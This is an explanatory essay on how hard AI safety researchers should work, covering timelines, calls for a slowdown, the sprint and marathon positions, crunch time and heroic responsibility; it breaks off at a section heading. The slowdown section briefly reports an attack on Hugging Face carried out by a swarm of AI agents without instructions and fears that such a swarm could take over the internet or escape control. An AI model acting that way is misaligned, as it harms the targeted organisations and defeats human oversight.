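# Sprint or marathon: urgency, working hours and personal sacrifice in AI safety

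## What the dispute is about

People who work on AI safety disagree about how hard they should work. Many of them think a company may, within a few years, build an AI system that could escape human control. If they are right, the usual reasons for keeping evenings and weekends free look weaker than in most jobs. A researcher who believes this has to decide how many hours to work and whether to give up things like sleep, a relationship, her savings or the chance to have children. The dispute is partly about empirical questions, such as how much the seventieth hour of a working week produces, and partly about what people can fairly ask of themselves and others.

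AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm. Technical researchers try to train models that pursue the goals their developers intend, a problem called alignment. They also test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to catch a model that acts against its instructions. Others draft regulation or advise governments. People in the field work for AI companies, nonprofit research groups and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

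Much of the argument about hours took place in two overlapping communities. The rationalist community grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Its members try to reason more accurately, often by putting explicit probabilities on their beliefs, and they took the danger of superhuman AI seriously long before most academics did. Effective altruism took shape at about the same time, with Oxford as an early centre. Its members use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Both habits shape the debate. Someone who already gives away a tenth of her income because the money does more good elsewhere will readily ask whether she could also do more good by working on Sundays. If she is used to writing down probabilities, she will want to know what chance of advanced AI by 2028 would justify the extra work.

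The dispute is heated because of how high some researchers say the stakes are. In September 2026, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, 2026). Joe Benton, who had just left a safety team at Anthropic, said many of his peers felt their companies were caught in a race: if they stopped, less conscientious people would take over, and if they went on, they might take part in enormous harm (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Almost any personal sacrifice looks small next to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, provided it reduces that chance, but how much one person's extra hours would reduce it is much less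 certain.

### Four meanings of "working harder"

Advice to work harder conflates working hours, intensity, sleep and the postponement of private goals. Up to a point, a person can change any one of these without changing the others much.

A week has 168 hours, and someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 left. A "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, takes 72 and leaves 40 for travel, housework, exercise, friends and family. That is a bleak week, but it still allows a full night's sleep. Working 100 hours leaves only 12, and in practice the extra work comes out of sleep. Arguments about a 60-hour week are therefore about giving up free time, while arguments about a 100-hour week are also about giving up sleep.

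Intensity is the amount of attention that goes into each hour. A researcher can raise it without staying later, by refusing meetings or dropping her least useful project, and she can also work a very long day at low intensity. Whether staying late is worthwhile depends on how much she would get done in the next hour (the marginal hour), which may be much less than in her average hour.

Sacrificing private goals is separate from working long hours. A person who works 45 hours a week may still put off having children, stop saving for retirement or let friendships lapse because she expects AI to change the world before any of it matters. The harms also appear at different times. Lost sleep can show the next day. Burnout, the exhaustion and detachment that follow prolonged strain, may take months or years to develop and can lead people to take leave or quit. Someone who never started a family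 may not feel the loss for a decade. Long hours also reduce slack, the spare time and energy in which people reflect, notice errors and change course, and this loss may go unnoticed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, gives a small example of the pressure. In *AI #196* (2026), he gave thanks for a real vacation and asked, "Will I ever dare take a vacation again?" A week later, in *AI #197* (2026), he was back on a "full seven-day schedule" and still behind. These remarks show how many days he was working, but not how much he slept or how good his work was on the seventh day.

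### When advanced AI may arrive

In this debate, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and a short timeline means within a few years. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, but forecasters define it differently. The AI Futures Project, which is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and produced the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a narrower milestone called the "Automated Coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

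The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) is at the far end. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, an outcome it gave a median chance of 80%. Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has one question about a weaker version of general AI and another about a stronger version.

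| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Stated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 | April |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | median mid-2030 | April |
| Metaculus | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July |
| Metaculus | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | July |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | median 2047 | June |
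| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if before 2100 | median 2050 | June |

Part of the two-decade gap comes from the definitions, since automating one occupation is easier than automating nearly all of them. The relevant date for a safety researcher may be earlier than either, because her work could lose most of its value once AI systems do the research that produces their successors, whether or not they can also do other jobs, such as practising law.

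The estimates also change. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 three months earlier, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). A forecaster commenting on the LessWrong version of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed himself between the two, then rechecked his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland, noting that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". If people plan their lives around a median, it will probably shift by a year or more while they are still carrying out the plan.

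AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier in its next update. The update came out late, partly because of what its writers called the "crunch" (a software and video game term for sustained overtime to meet a deadline) to publish another scenario. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster, put 60% on an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. By his estimate, there is a one in five chance that a person sprinting toward it would still be waiting after eight years.

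One of the group's methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the excess doubles every 3.5 months, as one adjusted reading of surveys of Anthropic's employees suggests, the wait is about 15 months. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, a five-month doubling time gives about 44 months. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers now can thus, on its own, double the time a researcher thinks she has.

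Evidence from the autumn was mixed. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that the finding moved many people toward shorter timelines. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objects that forecasters rely on benchmarks, which favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks than forecast, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. These findings may be compatible, because METR's estimate concerned "well specified tasks", as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest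 AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Naam argues that most research does not consist of such tasks.

### The calls for a slowdown

AI Futures Project's forecasts are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. During 2026, several people with influence over the pace of development said it should go slower than that.

The most prominent was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In June he wrote that if AI's abilities kept growing with computing power for "only a year or two longer", the result would probably be what he calls Powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In September, Amodei (2026) urged the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow its gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and cited a July attack on the company Hugging Face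 that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out without instructions. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and they spent that time on alignment.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models. If he is right, a month of safety research is worth more now than it was three years ago. A slowdown would lengthen the period in which that holds, so it would not obviously be a reason for researchers to work less hard.

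Amodei called for pacing AI development, not halting it. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's essay within a day or so, as Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Outside the AI companies, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, began a letter that called the pace of AI an emergency. It had almost 200 signatures, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

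Governments were less willing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese development. It also records the suspicion that the essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The company sold them in November, and eleven days after they began trading, Amodei announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (La Nación, 2026) adds that Anthropic had moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, and would wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next. These measures are a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but six weeks is a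 small part of a year or two.

On the same day, the British government published a letter to the prime minister from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of AISI. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques are adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They thought progress could accelerate markedly as early as 2027, but said they did not know when this would happen or how large the acceleration would be, and that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress (Inc. Russia, 2026). The letter supports urgency but gives no firm date to work toward.

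Even a successful slowdown would not settle how hard a researcher should push herself. If she expected an Automated Coder in mid-2028 and the slowdown delayed it by two years, she would be working toward 2030. That is soon enough to feel like an emergency, but she could burn out and have to stop before then.

### The positions

The sprint position is that short timelines justify working far beyond a pace people could sustain for many years. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, has argued for extreme hours on this ground. This kind of sprint is different from a company's release sprint, the intense weeks before a launch. The marathon position, which Center for Applied Rationality co-founder Anna Salamon has argued for, is that people should keep a pace they can sustain for years even if AI may arrive soon. Some people would save their energy for "crunch time", the final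 months or years before very powerful AI, when they expect safety work to matter most. Others start from heroic responsibility, the idea that a person must make sure the outcome is achieved whatever their formal role, which can lead people to overwork regardless of their timelines.

Two people who share a forecast of AI progress can still disagree about whether to sprint. One may think an hour of her work in 2026 is worth several in 2030, while the other expects to be more skilled and better placed later. They may disagree about whether the last hour of a 70-hour week adds anything when people are tired, and about whether people choose worse projects when they feel they are in an emergency. They may also give different weight to sacrifices that can't be undone if AI arrives late. A researcher who sets her own hours is also in a different position from an employee whose manager has decided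 that she should sprint.

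## The case for extreme hours when time is short

Shlegeris made a blunt argument for extreme hours in AI safety in a one-paragraph LessWrong comment on Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). Salamon had written that she saw people burn out more often than she thought optimal for reducing the danger from AI. Shlegeris, commenting as "Buck", asked how often would be optimal. He warned that he was very unconfident, but thought it plausible that "there should be high levels of burnout".

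Shlegeris gave the example of a person whom an alignment team would hire if she could "work obsessively for 60 hours a week", but not if she worked 35. Trying the longer week might burn her out and make her give up on alignment for good. He thought trying might still have the highest expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances), especially if her labor would lose value as more people entered the field.

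### The hiring bar

Burnout normally harms the field by taking away years of a person's work. Nobody would hire Shlegeris's candidate at 35 hours a week, so the field has no such years to lose. If she lasts 18 months at 60 hours, the field gets 18 months of work it would otherwise have gone without. If she burns out after three months, the field loses some of a manager's time, but most of the harm falls on her.

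She might work better if she rested more, as people often reply, but the longer week yields less in total only if her average hourly output falls below 58% of what it was at 35 hours. The threshold is higher if tired people make mistakes that colleagues have to fix.

Shlegeris's example supports letting a marginal candidate gamble on long hours, but it gives an organisation little reason to expect 60 hours a week from everyone. A researcher who clears the bar at 40 hours already has a job, and if she burns out, the field loses all the work she would have done later. The loss is even larger if she manages a team that depends on her.

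Salamon objected that a candidate's contribution is only her advantage over the next candidate, not everything she produces in the job. Suppose she would produce 100 units of useful research a year and the next person on the list would produce 90. By risking her health she adds 10 units, and she gives up whatever she could have done elsewhere at 35 hours. Even if there is no next candidate, leaving the job unfilled gives managers more time for everyone else. Employers tend to set the hiring bar roughly where a new hire stops being worth that time, so someone who barely meets it adds little.

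I think a smaller version of the argument survives this objection.

If the runner-up takes another safety job, the field keeps most of her work too, and gains more than 10 units. An organisation that can afford to hire anyone good enough, but can't fill its posts, has no runner-up. Going from 35 to 60 hours may also put a candidate well above the hiring bar. The case is therefore strongest for someone with rare skills who applies to a team with vacancies, and weakest for a junior engineer in a pool of a hundred applicants. A candidate can get some idea of which position she is in by asking the employer whom it would hire instead.

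Another commenter in the thread thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether one burns out, and suggested trying several teams to find work one could do for 60 hours a week. That lowers the risk but takes months, which someone with a short timeline may be unwilling to spend.

### Why an hour now may be worth more

Shlegeris's other premise was that labor loses value as the field grows. Suppose that the number of researchers doubles every year and that this halves the value of each person's work. If a researcher's first year is worth 1, her second is worth a half and her third a quarter, and even an endless career adds up to only 2. Her first two years account for three quarters of that total, so the field loses little if she burns out afterward. If the value falls by 20% a year instead, the first two years make up only 36% of the total.

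Shlegeris did not give a rate. Salamon, who made a similar bet about her own work in 2009 and later decided it was wrong, expected a new researcher's growing skill to roughly offset the decline. Anthropic recently moved staff to alignment and safety, the kind of influx that would lower the value of an additional worker. It would also raise the value of experienced people who can train the newcomers and would be hard to replace if they burned out.

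The value of a researcher's later work could also fall for reasons other than crowding. If AI takes over safety research in 2029, or escapes human control, a researcher who has paced herself for the 2030s will have saved her energy for work that no longer exists. Salamon conceded that 60 obsessive hours a week would probably beat 35 if only one engineering project mattered and its staff were relevant for only a year or two, though she did not think that was the situation in 2022.

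Forecasts have since moved toward her exception. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. That is high enough to change someone's plans, but it leaves a more than 70% chance that the field will still need that person in 2029.

Lintz (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, argues that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could justify making that scenario the top priority, because it would come first and preparing for it often takes little away from preparing for later arrival. This is reasonable advice about choosing projects, but it applies poorly to working hours, because a researcher who burns out in 2028 will have much less to contribute in 2032.

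Some slow work also has to start now to be useful later. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by the research group Forethought, gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time. Forethought also notes that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI arrives late. The community could do so only if its members were still fit to work.

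Long hours can also produce a result sooner, which matters when other people will build on it. Suppose a researcher needs 1,800 hours to build a tool that detects whether models hide their intentions. She would finish in 51 weeks at 35 hours a week, or in 30 weeks at 60. If she works equally well throughout, other teams get the tool almost five months sooner. But they also get any mistakes sooner, and if the tool measures the wrong thing, they may spend those five months relying on it.

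Competition between AI companies gives safety researchers deadlines they can't move. Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a model is one example. A person who works 35 hours a week has 70 hours in that window, and a person who works 60 has 120. Work done in the third week comes too late to affect the decision. A product launch or a vote on a bill can create the same pressure.

Salamon does not object to brief sprints of this sort. A fixed deadline justifies two hard weeks followed by rest, but deadlines justify a year of 60-hour weeks only if they come back to back. Overtime also risks speeding up the race. If safety staff finish their tests in ten days instead of fourteen, managers may simply launch four days earlier.

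Rob Bensinger, who also commented on Salamon's post, disputed the idea that working on AI risk is self-sacrifice. He wants to live and wants the people he loves to live, so preventing a catastrophe serves his own interests. He thought many people ask too little of themselves and wrongly assume they will break if they attempt harder things. But self-interest alone is a weak reason for extreme hours, because one person's overtime barely changes her own chance of survival and mostly benefits other people. Bensinger also said he was unenthusiastic about people shelving romance or children because of AI.

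### What "crunch time" means

Much of the writing about crunch time sounds like a call for longer hours, but most of it is about what to work on.

An early version, Raemon's *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* (2018), does discuss pace. It combines his own views with those of Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Raemon thought AGI within ten years was plausible, but wrote that ten or twenty years was "still a marathon, not a sprint". He allowed that a time might come for strategies people could not sustain, but said it had not come yet. His ten-year mark falls in 2028, so someone who accepts both his reasoning and Kokotajlo's forecast could now conclude that the time has come.

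Critch added that deep work has increasing returns, because four uninterrupted hours allow a kind of work that scattered half-hours don't, and a whole week allows more still. This is a reason to clear one's calendar before working longer hours. He also recommended buying time, for instance by paying for taxis, food delivery and assistants.

In January 2025, Lintz wrote that there was a good chance the field was entering crunch time. His reasons included shorter AI timelines, Donald Trump's return to the presidency and the efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He advised people to give less weight to plans that take several years, and to consider communications work or a job at a leading AI company. He did not argue for longer hours. Following his advice may help a researcher more than overtime would, because a project that would finish too late is no use however many hours she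 puts into it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at METR, gives the term a more precise meaning. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, she said that once AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading company, progress expected to take ten years or more might take a year or two, or even six months. She wants society to use that window, perhaps 6 to 18 months long, to move as much AI labour as possible from building stronger AI to protecting people from it. A company that did this alone would risk letting a rival catch up, so she hopes a clear alarm would help companies coordinate.

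Cotra expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. By March she was reporting that some of her January predictions for the year were already coming true. Nathan Labenz, who republished the interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), thought crunch time was "arguably here now". He urged people to stop waiting to get involved and to use AI as aggressively as possible in their work.

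Of these writers, only Shlegeris makes a case for accepting burnout from long hours. Raemon discusses personal pace, but in 2018 he advised against a sprint. The crunch-time arguments of Lintz, Cotra and Labenz concern what people and AI systems should work on, so a reader can accept all three without working longer hours.

### When AI does the research

Automation could make an hour of human work far more valuable or nearly worthless. Suppose AI speeds up safety research tenfold in 2028, and a team prepares by working 60 hours a week instead of 40 throughout 2027. If its members work as well in the extra hours as in the rest, the team gains the equivalent of 26 extra 40-hour weeks.

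If the AI no longer needs people in 2028, then 2027 was the team's last chance to contribute. But the AI could have done the 26 weeks of work gained through overtime in 2.6 weeks. That is a small gain for a year of overtime, though it is a tenth of a six-month window and might matter a great deal. If the AI instead multiplies the output of the people who direct it, each of their hours in 2028 is worth ten in 2027. If the team then lost three weeks of work to exhaustion, it would lose more than it gained from the year of overtime.

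Some safety researchers expect about 90% of the real work to fall in the window between the training of the first model that could cause a catastrophe and the moment its developer starts using it internally. They regard today's experiments as weak stand-ins for tests on that model, but still worth running because months of preparation now might save days or hours then. Teams learn which techniques to try first and who is good at what, and they build software they can reuse. On this view, people should work seriously now but protect their ability to work during the window, when there may be too few researchers.

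The value of long hours also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research reports the largest gains from automation on big software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, so human hours on such tasks are likely to lose value first. But a hiring bar of 60 hours is also most believable for these tasks, because an engineer with a clear specification can often make progress while tired. By 2026, automation had therefore weakened Shlegeris's argument for the jobs it fitted best. Hours spent choosing problems and judging doubtful results keep their value longest, but it is less clear that a sixtieth hour helps with that work.

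Some people who favor saving energy for crunch time still want a minority to sprint at all times, as a hedge against AI arriving sooner than most expect. The rest would have difficulty knowing when to start, because companies may add dangerous abilities piece by piece, with no single model marking the start of crunch time. Someone waiting for a clear signal could wait too long.

Cotra suggests that it might help to track the share of changes to a company's code that AI has mostly written and mostly reviewed. If that share climbs steeply, people are leaving the process, and progress can speed up. She also worries that companies will keep their most informative figures secret, in which case outside researchers could still be pacing themselves when the window opens.

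## The case for a pace that can be kept up

If nobody can tell when crunch time will begin, researchers have to decide how hard to work in the meantime. Salamon addressed this problem in the 2022 post that prompted Shlegeris's comment. People had told her they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency", and she asked which changes an emergency justifies. She thought the answer depends on how long the emergency will last and how well the person knows what would help.

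### How long, and how well mapped

People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals or exercise, calling in favors or running up credit card debt, which Salamon describes as borrowing from the future. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may be right to stay up all night, but someone with a year should probably go to bed at the usual time. The timescale differs by resource, so a researcher who expected the decisive moment in 18 months could run up some kinds of debt and still have no reason to cut her sleep.

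Salamon's second principle is that when people don't know what would solve a problem, they should mostly protect the abilities that help with many problems, even if this one is very important and time is short. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage, by contrast, knows exactly what she needs, so it may make sense for her to work long hours at a job that leaves her too dull for anything else.

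Suppose ten research approaches look equally promising and only one will work. A year of overtime adds 40 units of work to the approach a researcher has picked, but the expected gain is only 4, because she has a one in ten chance of having picked the right one. If she instead stays fresh enough to notice evidence for the right approach and switch to it, she might add 10. With these invented numbers, overtime is the better choice only if she has more than a one in four chance of having picked correctly.

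Salamon wrote that her conclusion depended more on the lack of a good map than on timescale. She would not have been too surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty, and the first principle gives little guidance across a range that wide. She also suspected that most people who were burning themselves out on one particular path could contribute at least as much by building general capacities, even over five years. Shorter forecasts since 2022 have therefore weakened her case less than they would have weakened one that assumed AI was distant. A credible plan for making advanced AI safe would weaken it more, but by Hubinger's account the field still has none for superintelligence.

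However, the second principle depends partly on how much time is left. A researcher who keeps her options open gains nothing if the right approach becomes clear too late for her to use it. Salamon's list of useful capacities includes scientific knowledge, engineering skill, practice at completing projects in groups, honesty, and the ability to love and to laugh. A person who starts learning a new science today may not master it before 2028, but staying alert and telling colleagues the truth can help as soon as next week. Short timelines weaken the case for building new capacities more than the case for protecting the ones people already have.

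In the same post, Salamon was still excited about people pushing their limits on work they enjoyed, and she thought fear of AI might work as a wake-up call, as a brush with death sometimes does. The fear might lead someone to drop pointless obligations, attempt riskier research or see more of their friends. To tell this apart from harmful overwork, she suggested looking at how the person lives. Someone who exercises, reads and takes up new interests is adding to their long-term abilities, while someone who relies on stimulants and has no time for a textbook is using them up.

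Salamon also judged the field by an unusual standard. In the comments on her post, she recalled a conversation in about 2008 about what success at drawing people into AI safety would look like. By 2022, funding had reached her highest hopes and the number of people who cared was pretty good. But she had also hoped these people would be making films, trying many kinds of science and watching for clues about AI, and the field had fallen short of that. Some people told her they could no longer enjoy an idle Saturday at the beach with friends, even when they set the day aside. If they are right about themselves, shorter hours alone would not restore their ability to enjoy time off.

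Bensinger thought the post was trying to correct a tendency to overwork, when some readers needed to hear the opposite. Salamon replied that she did not want a rallying cry against burnout. She feared people were endorsing the post to take a side, which would make it harder to argue openly about when long hours help.

### The concession to Shlegeris

Salamon began her long reply to Shlegeris by conceding that working 60 hours a week would probably beat working 35 on a single decisive engineering project. The people working on it might matter for only a year or two, either because AI was two years away or because many new people were about to arrive. She later added that in such a world the longer week might even feel saner, perhaps for as long as five years. Even then she would keep vacations and days of rest, because she expected that without them many people would work hard on "dumb subtasks".

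She thought the real situation in 2022 differed in several ways:

- AI was probably more than five years away, and the supply of researchers was growing, but not at a crazy rate. In two years, employers would want veterans who knew their methods.
- No single project made up most of what mattered.
- Nobody knew which safety strategies would work, and possibly none of the existing ones made sense.
- The work was subtle. It needed people who would notice when a project no longer made sense and would backtrack even if they lost face. She expected more of this from people averaging 35 hours than from people averaging 60.
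- Organisations wanted employees to believe in their plans, and employees who wanted to rise had reason to oblige. A person's confidence that her project was worth her health was therefore weak evidence that it was.

Only the first of these has clearly changed. Kokotajlo's forecast of an Automated Coder in mid-2028 leaves about as little time as Salamon assumed in her concession, and companies have begun moving staff into safety. The uncertainty about strategy is harder to remove. After a gathering of prominent effective altruists, a friend of Salamon's joked that everyone there worked for one of 30 organisations, and that they all agreed each had at most a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Taken literally, those chances add up to no more than 3%, and the friend complained that almost nobody discussed the rest.

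Salamon bet in 2009 that she needed to work hard for only about five years, or perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the AI safety effort. She concluded that she could cut corners in the meantime. Thirteen years later she still thought her contribution mattered. She had misjudged how fast other people would replace her, a mistake a researcher could make even with a perfect forecast of AI. But she joined a tiny field very early and became well known in it, and many people who join the much larger field now will be easier to replace.

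Shlegeris had asked whether a person should accept a known chance of burning out. Salamon replied that she had trouble imagining that state of mind, and apologised in case she was dodging the question. She was happy for people to try 60 hours and see how it went, especially if the challenge appealed to them. She worried more about what happens when people discuss one another as labor. She thought firefighters deciding whom to rescue can talk that way and stay sane because they can see what each choice will do, but she expected such talk to make people in a field as confused as AI safety afraid and less willing to share their doubts. Shlegeris answered that he agreed with a bunch of this and might explain later where he disagreed.

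### Chilling out in 2028

Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, made a different case for slowing down in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025). He proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as when he wrote, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. People would agree on the test before they had a new reason to keep going.

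He argued that fear is useful in a burning house because everyone needs to act at once. But if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, people can't stay in fight or flight for that long, and unless someone has a plausible way out, they will end up exhausted and in the same danger. He also expected people to burn out when they feel they must act but see no effect from what they do. He based this on what he had seen over the years, including deceit and ruthless tactics that he blamed on fear, and offered no measurements.

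Valentine's claim is about alarm rather than working hours. Someone who works 60 hours a week can be calmer than someone who works 40. A person persuaded by him might keep the same schedule but no longer read frightening forecasts at midnight.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong test. Most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI most likely between 2032 and 2037, and he estimated that a 2028 deadline made no sense for about 80% of the predictions on record. Most of those forecasters expected nothing terrible to happen by then. He expected life to become steadily more "crunch-like", and thought a better time to reconsider would be when companies could no longer scale up AI just by spending more and had to wait for the world to make more chips. Another commenter expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030, and suggested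 2032 or 2034.

Forecasts have shortened since that exchange, but Habryka's objection holds even for Kokotajlo, whose median for an Automated Coder falls some months after Valentine's checkpoint. Valentine said he had not known that so many forecasts were later, and accepted that a shared date was harder to choose than he had thought. But he worried that if no prediction could be proved wrong for a decade, people who were distressed for bad reasons would suffer that long before anyone checked. He wanted to know what they could observe by 2028 that would distinguish justified alarm from alarm that feeds on itself. A good answer would be useful whatever the right date is, but the replies mostly discussed evidence about AI instead.

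Others objected to the order. One thought sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 was exactly backwards, and said people should relax now and work harder as the end got near, unless they really believed it was less than two years away. Valentine agreed, but said he had not thought relaxing now was a real option. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested a rule based on timelines, in which people who expected the end in 2027 should commit to chilling out in 2028, and people who expected it in 2030 or later should take a break in 2026 and then continue. The advice to take a break in 2026 follows from Salamon's first principle, because rest helps only if enough time remains to use the energy it restores.

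### Working the same on any timeline

A commenter named Ben found the choice between sprinting and relaxing foreign. He had worked about as hard as he knew how since around 2015, and thought he would work about equally hard if his timeline became five years shorter or 15 years longer. He worked 50 to 70 hours a week and took two to four weeks of vacation a year. Whenever he had simply decided to work harder, he had failed. His hours depended on his projects, because users made demands and guests arrived for events on fixed dates.

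If many people are like Ben, advice about effort concerns something they can't control directly. They can still choose their projects, and a short timeline might lead them to pick ones with tighter deadlines and so work longer hours. Others can choose how hard they work. One person in the same thread did his best work in short, unpredictable bursts followed by rest. He said he would try to push past his normal limits if he were a year away from the singularity, when AI begins to transform the world very rapidly, but he thought doing so now was a bad idea.

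Some researchers have argued that newcomers should also follow a normal career path. When an Effective Altruism Forum user asked some years ago whether crunch time had come, one AI safety researcher said no. He advised newcomers to follow an ordinary plan, such as entering the best AI doctoral program they could and learning to do research. He would much rather have significantly better help in five or ten years than poor help now, though he was confident that a minority of his colleagues would disagree.

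That advice is riskier now. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish after the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for an Automated Coder. But an untrained newcomer who skips the doctorate won't become useful just by working 60 hours a week. She may do better with a shorter apprenticeship, which changes how she trains more than how long she works each day.

### Does "sustainable" mean a number of hours?

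Salamon's post sets no limit on working hours. In her reply, she wrote that the main question was how to create conditions in which people can see what matters and act on it, whether that takes 35 hours or 60. She took those figures from Shlegeris's example.

Other advocates of rest give specific numbers. One of Ben's critics claimed that people get "dumb fast after hour 40" and that longer weeks backfire after about 12 weeks. A commenter who worked about 60 hours replied that he had done similar things for much longer than 12 weeks. He defended 70 hours as reasonable for those who feel good doing it, since that is two thirds of the time left after setting aside nine hours a day for sleep and getting ready for it. The critic answered that bankers and consultants say the same thing before they burn out. The critic also argued, more modestly, that a person who takes four weeks of vacation instead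 of two works 48 weeks instead of 50, so she comes out ahead if rest makes her just over 4% more productive.

In the discussion of *Advice to a new EA org employee*, one participant said the choice between working 40 and 60 hours a week was not obvious, because longer hours probably raise the risk of burnout but a person gets much more done while keeping them up. The manager of a conference team at an effective altruism organisation wanted people to work the hours at which they did their best work sustainably, whether that was 40 or 60. A reader pointed out that some people can't manage 40, and the manager agreed that the range should extend lower. She had also seen people cut their hours to make better decisions and get promoted as a result.

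The same person's limit can change with the job. Another commenter thought burnout came from effort that no longer feels rewarding, not from long hours as such. An engineer whose users thank her every week might keep up 55 hours a week for years, while a theorist who can't tell whether she has made progress might wear out at 45. This is a conjecture, but if it's true, it's bad news for AI safety, where people often wait years to learn whether their work helped.

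"Sustainable" also doesn't specify a length of time. Someone may be able to work 55 hours a week for three years but not for ten. If she is sure that AI will take over her work in 2029, a pace she can keep up for three years is sustainable enough. If she gives that a 30% chance, she should expect to need a pace she can keep up for longer, and she can't tell from three good years at 55 hours whether the fourth will go well. One effective altruist preferred to compare the work to an endurance hunt, in which nobody knows the distance and it is sometimes right to run flat out. If a hunter collapses, companions also have to leave the chase to help.

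## Heroic responsibility as a reason to overwork

A person with no fixed timeline and no demanding employer can still feel unable to stop working because she thinks the outcome depends on her. The idea of heroic responsibility, which can produce this feeling, comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. In the novel, Harry tells Hermione that reporting bullies to Professor McGonagall would not end her duty to the girls they have been beating up. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility*, a page that collects essays on the idea, quotes his speech: "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." Harry says that following the rules or trying her best is no excuse, and that her job is finished only when the girls are permanently safe.

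### What it asks

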